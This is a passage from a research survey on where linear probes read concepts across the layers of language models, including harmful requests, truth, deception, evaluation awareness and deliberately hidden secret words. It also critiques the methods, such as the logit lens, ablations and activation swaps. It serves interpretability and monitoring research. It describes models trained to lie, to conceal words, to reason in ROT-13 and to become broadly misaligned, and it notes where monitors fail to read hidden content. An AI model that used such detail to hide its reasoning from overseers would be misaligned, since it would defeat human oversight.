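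## Where safety-relevant concepts become readable in language models

The depth at which a concept becomes readable depends heavily on what the label describes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports probe accuracy across layers for several labels, using the same 28-layer model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the same kind of linear probe at the last prompt token. The probe for whether a question concerns events after the model's training cutoff is most accurate at layer 13 and stays accurate in later layers. The probe for whether the answer will be correct is most accurate at layer 18, though it does nearly as well at every layer from 10 to 28. The probe for whether a failed answer will be a refusal or a wrong statement keeps improving up to layer 28.

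These shapes probably reflect the depth at which the information each probe needs becomes available. Nearly every question about recent events names a year, so once attention has carried the year to the last token, the probe needs little else. Whether an answer will be correct depends on whether the model finds the fact, which presumably takes more layers. The refusals almost all begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When the refusal probe's weights are multiplied by the model's output matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens are all versions of "as". The probe therefore reads the coming word, which the model finishes choosing only near the last layer.

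How a probe's performance varies across layers depends on the model as well as the label. The same refusal probe also peaks at the last layer in Llama 3.2 3B, but at layer 19 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

### Harmful requests

Probes for harmful requests can be accurate from the earliest layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained linear probes for many kinds of harm on the attention output of each layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy was high at nearly every layer, with a dip at layer 2. But average accuracy fell from 0.90 on test data to 0.65 on data from a different distribution, and for probes on the residual stream it fell from 0.89 to 0.60. Much of what these probes learned was therefore specific to the dataset, probably its wording.

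*NeuroBreak* (2025) reports a clearer rise, from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones. Its dataset includes attacks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Attacks often disguise the harmful wording, which may be why the figure is lower in the shallow layers.

The best layers lie deeper for the XSTest prompts that Tsatsos used, which have alarming words in both classes. Tsatsos split the prompts into eight groups and chose the layer for testing each group using the other groups. The median choice was 0.56 of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, 0.68 and 0.69 through two Qwen models with 28 and 64 layers, and 0.85 through a Qwen model with 48 layers. The probes reached an AUC between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. The exact layers are uncertain, since the choice for Llama ranged from 0.41 to 0.75 depending on which group Tsatsos left out.

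Together, the three studies suggest that harm becomes readable in later layers when the wording makes it less obvious. This is only a plausible interpretation, because the studies also differ in their models and monitors.

### Truth

The success of early-layer probes on simple statements about cities is partly misleading. Poulis and colleagues show that these probes mostly use a direction that works for affirmative sentences but gets negated ones backwards. In effect, such a probe detects whether "Paris" and "France" belong together and ignores the word "not". At layer 7, the probe's alignment with this direction was about 0.38, compared with 0.1 for a direction that works for both kinds of sentence. By the middle layers, the probe aligned more with the general direction.

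This is another XOR, because a statement is true if the city and country match and there is no "not", or if they don't match and there is one. A linear reader therefore can't read whether the statement is true until a layer has combined the two facts.

Studies disagree about what happens after the middle layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds a peak in the middle layers for every model and dataset it tests. *DePass* (2025), which reads the final token in six Llama and Qwen models, finds that accuracy improves with depth and often exceeds 90% in the middle-to-late layers. The two papers test different statements, and both may be reporting small differences on a plateau.

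*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives a more precise answer for Llama-3.1-8B, the 13th of 32 layers. But it uses a different measure, the variance between true and false statements divided by the variance within each group. This ratio falls when unrelated variation grows, even if a linear probe could ignore that variation, so it can peak at an earlier layer than probe accuracy. For Llama-2-7B, the same study found truth much less prominent in the early-middle layers and less consistent between topics.

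No single layer seems to contain all the usable evidence about truth. *HalluTracer* (2026) found that probes do better in the first half of the network in some models and in the second half in others. Averaging probe scores across all layers beat the best single layer in all 18 conditions, by 0.55 to 5.15 points of AUC. Part of this gain may come from averaging out the errors of individual probes, which would help even if every layer held the same evidence.

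### Deception and harmful behaviour

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined slightly towards the end. Model size affected accuracy at least as much as layer depth did. Probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter models stayed at chance, those on models above 7 billion reached 70–80%, and those on versions trained for reasoning exceeded 90%.

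*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this curve to choose where to place its probes. It compares probes at 20% of the network's depth, the setting used in an earlier benchmark of lies, with probes at 66%, chosen to avoid what it calls a sharp decline in the final third. Boxo and colleagues describe the decline as slight, so probing at 66% avoids a smaller decline than the paper suggests.

Probe accuracy can also rise across layers for reasons that have little to do with deception. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) told models to answer truthfully or to lie about simple statements, and used probes at the final prompt token to predict the answer. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The paper concludes that the model encodes its decision fairly early. But if a model always lies when told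 to, a probe trained only on that condition can predict the answer by reading whether the statement is true and reversing the result. The peak for Llama is indeed close to the 13th layer found for truth.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studies models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow data. Probes for harmful behaviour had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.95, highest at layers 32 to 48 and slightly lower in the final layers. Probes for the same models' self-assessments had an AUC above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards, with almost no variation between layers.

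### Awareness of being tested

The results for evaluation awareness are the least consistent. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, the best probes for Llama-3.3-70B were at layers 23 and 24 of 80 for four of the six training datasets, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.83. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.58. The paper cites an AUC of 0.64 at layer 71 as a sign that later layers are worse. However, that is the best score for another training dataset, so it does not show how the AUC for any one dataset changes after layer 24.

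*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found peaks mostly in the early-to-middle layers, with similar patterns within a model family. Qwen-2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B were exceptions, peaking at layers 2 and 3 respectively, both within the first 5% of the network. The paper suggests that these models may have seen evaluation data in training. A simpler explanation is that test prompts differ from other prompts in surface features, since the model's state at layer 2 still closely reflects the words in the prompt.

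*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) lists the best layer for 20 model variants. Its relative depth ranges from 0.07 to 0.98 in the nine base models, but falls between 0.34 and 0.55 in eight of the eleven variants with further training. The best layer's AUC ranges from 0.60 to 0.86 across variants, while the average over layers is between 0.46 and 0.66, so most layers are close to chance and the best layer's score may be partly luck.

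The individual curves in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) are also jagged. For Gemma 3-4B, the AUC at layers 12 to 15 is 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72. Neighbouring states in the residual stream differ only by the output of one layer, so the concept is unlikely to appear, vanish and reappear. The jaggedness seems more likely to come from a direction that transfers poorly from the training examples to the test prompts.

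The usual method may add to the problem. *Probing and Steering* computes its direction from the token that answers a question about being tested, but applies it to the average over all tokens of a prompt. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* has the same mismatch. Their curves therefore measure both how readable the concept is and how well the direction transfers from that token to the average.

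### Hidden and suppressed concepts

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without writing it. They averaged the hidden states over each response and trained linear probes to identify which of five secret words the copy had been trained to use, or whether the response came from the original model. The probes were more than 98% accurate at layers 9, 18 and 27 of 36, even on answers to questions like "What is 15 times 27?"

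Each word had four copies, and states from every copy appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes may have recognised the copies rather than the words. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes on one kind of copy and tested them on others. They report that the words remained readable in many of these combinations, which is better evidence that the probes recognised the words themselves.

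In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention a concept, then compared a probe's output on these prompts with its output on prompts where the concept was absent. At the last token, the difference peaked at 0.28 at layer 3 and then faded. With activations averaged over all tokens, the difference was 0.63 at layer 1 and stayed high through nearly all 32 layers. The prompt names the forbidden concept, so the average includes the word's own vector from the start.

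The last-token signal did not fade in the same way when the prompt allowed the model to talk about the concept. When the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it, the largest difference, 0.53, came at the last layer. This fits the idea that a described concept becomes readable only after the model has resolved what the description refers to, although these prompts also produced an early rise at the last token.

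The table gives the depth at which the score was highest, as a fraction of the network's total depth, for studies that report a layer for a particular model.

| Label and source | Model (layers) | Position and reader | Depth of highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after training, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | Qwen3-1.7B (28) | Last token, linear on 16 components | 0.46 |
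| Correct answer, same source | Qwen3-1.7B (28) | Same | 0.64 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, same source | Qwen3-1.7B (28) | Same | 1.00 |
| Harmful request, Tsatsos | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Last 8 tokens, linear | 0.56 |
| Truth, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Ratio of variances | 0.41 |
| Answer under instruction, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | Last token, linear | 0.44 |
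| Answer under instruction, same source | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (42) | Last token, linear | 0.50 |
| Being tested, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* | Llama-3.3-70B (80) | All tokens, difference of means | 0.29–0.30 |
| Forbidden concept, Ramnauth and Scassellati | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Last token, linear | 0.09 |

The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B have peaks at depths of 0.09, 0.41, 0.44 and 0.56, so there is no single depth at which this model becomes readable.

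### Why the last layers can be harder to read

Attention in each layer uses the previous layer's output. No attention layer follows the last layer, so the model uses its output only to predict the next token at that position. Training does not reward keeping any other information readable there.

The residual stream only adds, however, so a concept can become harder to read without anything removing it. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts have average scores of 1 and −1 along some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. If the scores are normally distributed,

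AUC = Φ(distance between the means / (√2 × standard deviation)) = Φ(2.83) = 0.998

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Now let the late layers add content about the next token that varies independently along the same direction, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The total standard deviation becomes √(0.5² + 1.5²) = 1.58, and the AUC falls to Φ(0.89) = 0.81. A linear probe can avoid this loss if the added content also shows up along another direction, because it can then subtract it. It needs enough training data to find the right weights.

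A method that compares whole vectors counts all variation equally, so one would expect next-token content to interfere with it more than with a linear probe. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the states at each layer on 32 text tasks, including clustering and ranking, which usually depend on distances between vectors. The networks included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The paper suggests that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective. The late declines reported for truth and deception probes are mostly small, which fits the expectation that linear probes are less affected.

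The late layers can also replace one kind of content with another. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They could often read the plain English word by applying the model's output matrix to intermediate states. This worked best around layer 58 of 80, after which the model has to prepare the encoded letters.

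A similar thing happens when a text contradicts what a model learned in training. In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B texts and let it answer directly from its best intermediate layer. The share of answers that followed the text rose from 43% to 66% when the text contradicted the model's knowledge, and fell from 91% to 87% when the two agreed. The later layers therefore seem to help the model recall facts but also to suppress some of what the text said.

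### The logit lens and trained readers

Fang and Marks used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final rescaling step and output matrix W to an intermediate state:

p = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the vocabulary. The method needs no labels or training, but it assumes that layer l already stores its content in the form that the last layer uses. A trained affine lens avoids this assumption by first replacing hₗ with (I + Aₗ)hₗ + bₗ. Training fits the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ separately at each layer so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final output.

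Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the affine lens with the logit lens on Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. After the first layer of the 32-billion-parameter models, the affine lens already ranked the model's eventual token first at about 20% of positions, out of a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens. The logit lens recovered almost nothing until the last part of the network. The early successes need not involve much planning, since the next token is often easy to guess from the current one alone. But the comparison does show that the choice of reader matters a lot. A linear reader with trainable weights can compensate for a rotation of the hidden state, while the same rotation can ruin the result for a reader with fixed weights.

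Lombardo and colleagues divide the network into three phases by how the affine maps change between layers. The first phase, on average 20% of the depth, introduces candidates for the next token. The middle phase, 59%, narrows them down, and the last, 21%, encodes the selected token in a form that the output matrix can use. Deeper models have a longer middle phase, but their last phase has roughly the same number of layers. If this last phase causes the late decline in probe accuracy, the decline should begin roughly the same number of layers before the end across models, rather than at a fixed fraction of the depth. Comparing models by fraction of depth would then be somewhat misleading.

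The logit lens does not work equally well on all models. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) left Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B out of its layerwise analysis because the lens gave no meaningful predictions at their intermediate layers.

Bersia and Gaintseva found the same gap with secret words. At layer 18, they applied the logit lens to the average difference in states between a fine-tuned copy and the original model. The secret word ranked high when a cooperative copy was giving hints. When copies refused to answer or dealt with an unrelated question, its rank was sometimes close to what shuffled labels would give, although the probes stayed above 98%.

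The gap is even larger in activation oracles, which are copies of Qwen3-8B that receive another model's hidden states and answer questions about them. One oracle was trained on states from a model hiding the word "leaf". At its layer 33, a linear probe identified the secret word 93% of the time. Yet for a cooperative model hiding "leaf", the output matrix gave that word a median rank of 8,788. In an oracle trained on the original model, the probe did about as well, at 94%, but the median rank was 3. Fine-tuning left the word readable by a probe but changed whether the oracle would name it.

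The probe's task is easier because it chooses among five words and has labelled examples, while the output matrix ranks about 150,000 tokens. A monitor's task is usually like the probe's, since its operator knows in advance which concept to look for. An auditor who doesn't know what a model may be hiding cannot train such a probe, so the logit lens is more useful for auditing despite its failures.

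### V-information measured by layer

Several papers estimate V-information at each layer of a language model, but their readers differ too much for their curves to be compared. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) follows the definition most closely. It trains a linear classifier on each layer of LLaMA 2 Chat 13B and uses a vector of zeros to represent the absence of input. Given that vector, a linear classifier can only return the same probabilities every time, as the definition requires. The paper finds that V-information distinguishes easy from difficult datasets better than accuracy does.

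Yuan and colleagues use the logit lens as the reader, so the family V contains only one function and there is nothing to optimise. The label is the answer given in the text. Their estimate rises through part of the network and then levels off or falls, and in Llama models it is generally higher in the middle than at the end. It measures how close each layer is to producing the answer through the model's own output matrix. A rise may mean that the model has computed the answer, or only that it has converted an answer it had already computed into a form the output matrix can decode. Such a conversion would change a trained linear reader's estimate much less.

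Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, also use the output matrix without training, on Llama 3 and Phi-3 models. They measure how much a passage of text helps each layer predict the words of a question about it. This measure rises and falls with depth, and they conclude that layers both create and lose usable information. But a fixed reader such as the output matrix cannot ignore a misleading hidden state. This violates V-information's condition of optional ignorance, so even the average score can fall below zero, the minimum for true V-information.

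One example is a story about a fish named Asta, followed by the question "What was the name of the fish?" At the last layer, the story improves the prediction of the question by 1.2 bits per token. Summed over all layers, the score is −6.8, so the story makes the predictions worse at many earlier layers. Single examples can score negative even with a proper reader, but a total this low probably results more from applying the output matrix to states it was not trained on than from the story.

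The sum is still useful as a detector. Kim and colleagues found that it separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than any single layer's score. Unlike a trained probe, it needs no labelled examples. However, a low score at some layer is no reason to expect a trained probe to fail there.

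## Whether a rise in accuracy shows that a layer computed the concept

A rise in accuracy at some layer does not by itself show that the layer computed the concept. *Derivational Probing* (2025) probes every layer of BERT for grammatical structure and, using a measure called the expected layer, finds that small phrases emerge in lower layers than the overall structure of the sentence. It concludes that BERT builds sentences from the bottom up. That may be right, but the same accuracy curves could arise in other ways.

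### Rival explanations

The residual stream can carry a concept forward from an earlier layer that computed it, so high accuracy at layer 20 does not show that layer 20 computed the concept. In an extreme case, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes on Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, and they were perfect at all 32 layers, although interventions indicated that layer 5 was the one that mattered. A weaker probe that read a single axis was also perfect at layer 5, but it did well throughout layers 0 to 15, so it did not single out layer 5 either.

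The computation may have happened at another token, and attention may then have moved the result to the position the probe reads. This is a serious possibility when a probe reads a full stop or a chat marker. How much content gathers at such tokens depends on the model. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) intervened on the punctuation tokens of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma and found that the effects differed starkly between models. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for preserving the model's performance at several layers.

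A layer may also just rescale or rotate the hidden states. This doesn't change the accuracy a linear probe with unconstrained weights can reach, but it can greatly raise the accuracy of a penalised probe or the logit lens.

A fourth possibility is that the input's surface wording already reveals the label, and accuracy rises because the layers collect the telltale words in one place. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) gives an example from images, where linear regression on the raw pixels, before any layer had run, predicted properties of the pictured scenes with an R² of 0.995 on one dataset and 0.998 on another, though only 0.496 on a third.

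Finally, the probe may do the last step itself. In the XOR example, the probe did the subtraction that gives the label, so the network didn't have to. A probe with 4,096 weights can similarly add up hundreds of weak cues that the network never combines.

### Two networks with the same curve

Suppose every prompt consists of a start marker, a word and a full stop. There are four equally likely words, and each word's vector contains a different pair of bits, x₁ and x₂. The label is y = x₁ XOR x₂. Apart from some entries that set the attention pattern, each hidden state has three entries, which start as (x₁, x₂, 0) at the word and (0, 0, 0) at the other two tokens. The monitor reads the hidden state at the full stop.

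In network A, the MLP of layer 1 computes

relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which equals y, and adds it to the third entry. It applies the same formula at the full stop, but both inputs are zero there, so it adds nothing. In layer 2, attention copies the third entry from the word to the full stop, and the MLP is idle.

In network B, layer 1 does nothing. In layer 2, attention copies x₁ and x₂ from the word to the full stop, where the MLP then computes y with the same formula.

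| | Word, after layer 1 | Full stop, after layer 1 | Full stop, after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (x₁, x₂, y) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, y) |
| Network B | (x₁, x₂, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (x₁, x₂, y) |

In both networks, a linear probe at the full stop is right 50% of the time before and after layer 1, and 100% of the time after layer 2. Measured in bits, both curves are 0, 0, 1. But network A computed the label in layer 1, at the word, while network B computed it in layer 2, at the full stop.

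A probe on the word's activations after layer 1 distinguishes network A from network B, because it is perfectly accurate in A and at most 75% accurate in B. Checking which part of layer 2 writes y at the full stop also distinguishes them, because attention writes it in A and the MLP writes it in B. Removing layer 2 does not distinguish them, because the full stop then holds no information about y in either network.

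Swapping states between two prompts with different labels shows whether layer 1 computed the label only if the swap leaves out the ingredients x₁ and x₂. Exchanging the whole states at the word, after layer 1, changes the label at the full stop in both networks, because in network B the swap carries x₁ and x₂ with it. Exchanging only the third entry changes the label in network A but not in network B.

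### What a rise does establish

An affine step cannot raise the best performance that a linear reader with unconstrained weights can reach. So if held-out performance rises from one layer to the next by more than chance and imperfect training can explain, either the layer performed a nonlinear computation that the reader cannot do, or attention brought in content from another position.

This rules out two other explanations for the gain in accuracy: that the probe could already make full use of the concept at this position, and that the layer only rotated or stretched the state. The layer may still have moved information from another position, or the probe may be picking up on the prompt's wording or completing the computation itself. The layer's nonlinear computation may also have identified a correlated property of the prompt rather than the concept, which would raise accuracy too.

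A linear reader with separate weights for every position would also rule out simple movement as the cause of a rise in accuracy, because copying a vector from one fixed position to another is linear. For a prompt of 100 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, that reader would need 409,600 weights, far more than one can train on a typical probing dataset.

The absence of a rise is even weaker evidence about whether a layer computed the concept. In network A, the accuracy curve at the full stop is flat across layer 1, even though that layer computed the label.

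### Peak, centre of mass, onset and steepest rise

Papers usually reduce an accuracy curve to a single number, most often the layer with the highest accuracy. That number rules out none of the other explanations for a rise. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) found that accuracy peaked before the last layer in all 42 combinations of model and task, and between one third and two thirds of the depth in 35 of them. The models included transformers, state-space models (which carry content along the text differently), and hybrids of the two. A pattern this general is weak evidence about the mechanism in any one of them. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compares three methods of extracting the vectors on ten models, because the apparent location of a concept may depend on the method.

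The centre of mass averages the layer numbers, weighted by accuracy. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, define it as

CoM = Σ l·aₗ / Σ aₗ

where aₗ is the accuracy at layer l, and divide it by the highest layer number so that it lies between 0 and 1. They probed three models for relations between words, such as synonymy, and found a centre close to 0.5 for every relation in every model. The formula hardly allows anything else. If accuracy in a 32-layer model jumps from 50% to 100% exactly halfway, the centre of mass is 0.59. If accuracy stays at chance throughout, it is 0.50. Subtracting chance from each accuracy first would move the former to 0.76 and leave the latter undefined, as it should be. Diera and Scherp also found that the peak layers were unstable, and they conclude that there are no unique "relation layers".

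The onset, the first layer at which a probe passes some threshold, is better evidence that a layer computed the concept. Probes on earlier layers fell below the threshold, so the layer did not just carry forward a concept that was already readable at that position. If the threshold is the accuracy of a text classifier instead of chance, the onset also rules out any wording cues that classifier can find. However, the layer may still have copied the concept from another position, or the probe may have finished the computation itself. If the threshold is statistical significance, the onset also depends on the size of the test set, because smaller advantages become detectable as the test set grows.

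*Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) proposes measuring each layer's gain over the previous one instead of looking for the best layer. The guarantee described above applies to the steepest rise in held-out accuracy or bits, but it covers only the gain. Conditional probing, with the previous layer as the baseline, would measure the gain more precisely by ignoring what the new layer lost. Networks A and B still have the same steepest rise.

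The guarantee no longer holds if one tracks the probe's raw score. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept's belief layer as the layer where the mean score of the positive examples rises most in a single step, provided that accuracy there is close to its peak. It argues that high accuracy may come from content the residual stream has merely retained, while a steep rise shows that the model is actively building the concept. But the score, w·h, also grows when hidden states get longer, as they do with depth. Every curve also has a steepest step, so finding one doesn't show that the layer built the concept. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, the belief layer was layer 1, where the probe was right only 55.2% of the time.

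### The layer where a direction settles

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tracks a concept's direction across layers instead of accuracy. The study covers 17 concepts, such as deception, negation and urgency, in 29 models. For each concept, it uses about 250 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. The direction at a layer is the difference between the two groups' mean states, scaled to length 1. Henry divides the network into regions around each local peak in the separation between the groups, and the geometric evolution map records how the direction changes across each region.

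The directions turned a long way between the start and end of a region, with an average cosine of 0.285 (1 means no change and 0 means a right angle). Sampling error cannot explain most of the turn, because two estimates from separate halves of the data at the same layer had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models. Henry notes that this check used the peak layer, where the estimates are least noisy.

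A turn does not imply that the old direction is gone. Because the residual stream is a sum, the difference between the means at the end of a region is the old difference plus what the layers in between have added. If the addition is at right angles to the old difference and r times as long, the cosine is

1 / √(1 + r²)

A cosine of 0.285 corresponds to r = 3.4, with the old difference still fully present. So the direction can turn because later layers add new evidence, write the old evidence in a new form, or do both.

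Henry proposed taking the probe from the last layer of a region, where the direction has supposedly settled. As a test, Henry removed this direction at the layer just after the region and measured how much of the separation was left at the end of the network. This worked better than removing the direction at the peak in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69%). But the layer after a region is also deeper than the peak, so fewer layers remain in which the model can restore the separation. Henry's layers did better than other layers matched for depth, with the same number of removals on both sides, in only 263 of 493 cases (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

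An earlier, single-layer version of this control produced a win rate of 94.5%. It compared removal at an average of 2.6 layers with removal at a single layer that was usually much shallower. The second version of the paper withdraws the claim and attributes the advantage to depth.

The settling layer therefore doesn't rule out any of the rival explanations. It also doesn't measure settling, because Henry computes it from the boundaries of the separation curve, not from the rotation. For 45% of the regions, the boundary is the last layer of the network.

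### Applying one layer's probe to another

No summary of the curve can distinguish network A from network B, so one needs other tests. The easiest is to apply one layer's probe to the states of another layer without retraining it. If the probe from layer 10 does as well at layer 20 as a probe trained there, the residual stream has carried the signal forward to layer 20.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes at each layer to predict a numerical measure of a model's preferences, then tested each probe at every other layer. A probe trained at any layer from about 26 on predicted well at any other layer in that range. Probes transferred poorly between the early and late halves of the network, and the directions they found in the two halves were close to perpendicular. High accuracy at layer 50 therefore mostly reflects a signal carried forward from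 earlier layers.

The failure between the halves is harder to interpret, because the network may have rewritten the same content in a new direction or replaced one kind of evidence with another. The test also cannot detect movement between tokens.

### Splitting a score into attention and MLP parts

The score of a linear probe splits exactly, because the residual stream is a sum:

w·h_L = w·h₀ + Σ w·Attentionₗ + Σ w·MLPₗ

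*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured how much MLPs and attention each contributed along a direction that separates questions about real things from questions about invented ones. MLPs added 42.3 to the gap between the two groups, and attention added 7.5. Layers 18 to 25 each added about 5 to 7.

The paper then switched off attention in layers 17 to 25. The model refused to answer 75% of questions about invented things, up from 60%, and correctly answered 95% of questions about real things, down from 100%. Movement of information between tokens in these layers therefore cannot be the main source of the late rise. Switching attention off from layer 13 on destroyed the answers, so earlier movement may well matter.

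For a reader that is not linear, *TPA* (2025) evaluates the readout Φ before and after each part of a layer and takes the differences:

attention's share = Φ(h′ₗ) − Φ(hₗ₋₁)

the MLP's share = Φ(hₗ) − Φ(h′ₗ)

These also add up to the total, apart from a correction for the model's final rescaling step.

Both methods attribute a result to whichever part of the network writes it last. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models learn a rule from labelled examples in the prompt. Some attention heads collect the labels, and heads in the last six layers copy this information into the answer. The paper describes the collecting heads as the source of the answer. In the exact split, though, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed only 0.14 to the answer's score, while the last six layers contributed 0.66.

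*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists ways such a split can mislead. A later head may amplify or cancel an earlier contribution, and a later MLP may turn an output with no component along the direction into one that has it. In network A, the split at the full stop attributes everything to attention in layer 2, which is a reason to repeat the split at the word, where the content came from.

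### Removing a direction and measuring again

A removal takes the component along a unit vector u out of the hidden state:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The model then continues from h′. Elazar and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2021 as amnesic probing. They removed the information a probe had found and measured how much worse the model became at its own task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts their finding that a property's probe accuracy need not correlate with its importance for the task.

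One can also train a new probe after the removal to check whether the concept is still readable by other means. When Henry did this in GPT-2, removing the direction reduced a probe's score on held-out examples from 0.995 to 0.64. In Gemma-2-2B, the score barely changed (0.948 before, 0.95 after). Henry attributes this to Gemma-2 spreading each concept over many more directions, which makes 250 pairs too few to estimate the difference of means reliably. If a removal has no effect, it may therefore have missed the concept, and one should retrain a probe before concluding that the model does not use the concept.

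One can test where a later signal comes from by removing the direction at an early layer and measuring the signal at a later one. Henry did this in three models for concepts with several regions. Removing only the shallower directions reduced the separation at the deepest region in 37 of 42 cases. This suggests that the late signal partly depends on the early one, although Henry declines to infer a causal order.

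### Swapping states between prompts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) used both swaps and probes on a 12-layer vision transformer that counts squares and rectangles. The model has one token for each patch of the image and a summary token from which it produces the answer. By the middle layers, a probe on the summary token identified the count with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping this token changed the answer only when the swap was made in the final layers.

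The tokens that showed objects behaved in the opposite way. In the middle layers, probes read the count from them poorly, but when Huang and Chang moved such a token from a two-object image into a one-object image, at a place where both showed the same object, the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes on these tokens were more than 90% accurate, but swapping the tokens had no effect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still collecting the count from the object tokens in the middle layers and has stopped by the final layers. Network B shows how a token can matter even when probes read it poorly, since its word contains the information that determines the label, but in a form that a linear probe cannot combine.

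Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how a model represents the expertise of its conversation partner, which it has to infer. They generated 28 dialogues about research plans between characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor, none of whom mentions any credentials. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe at the position just before the model's next turn was most accurate at layer 8, where it identified the partner's level 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 32% for surface features of the text. By layer 40 of 80, the probe was close to chance.

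They then took pairs of dialogues that differ in one participant's level, added the difference between their states at layer L, and measured the effect with a probe at the last layer:

E(L) = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

Here p is the last probe's probability for the level in the source dialogue. E was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 on. Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents expertise early but uses it only in the second half of its layers. As further evidence, late swaps changed about a third of the five most probable next tokens, while swaps at layer 8 changed almost none.

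The rise in E is partly inevitable, because E must reach 1 at the last layer and a later change has fewer layers in which to fade. The last probe is also poor at recognising expertise in new dialogues, so E may measure how well any difference between two particular conversations survives, whether or not that difference is expertise. And a swap at one position in layer 8 may fail even if the model uses the concept from that layer on, because the other tokens still hold the original conversation and later attention can read it again.

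### Concept-targeted attribution

Palit and colleagues trace a probe's score back to the parts of the network that produced it. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to approximate the MLPs' outputs as a sum of a few active features from a large set. Each feature responds to some pattern and adds fixed vectors to the output of its own layer and later ones. They also hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values on the prompt. The path from any feature to any later value in the network is then linear, so the feature's contribution to that value is easy to calculate.

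Earlier work used attribution to explain the next token's score. Concept-targeted attribution instead explains the probe's score, and keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect.

Palit and colleagues traced both targets on the same prompts and sorted the features by whether they matter only for the probe, only for the output, or for both. They then removed each group on 50 prompts per concept. The table gives the probe's mean score in Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose most probable next token changed.

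| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

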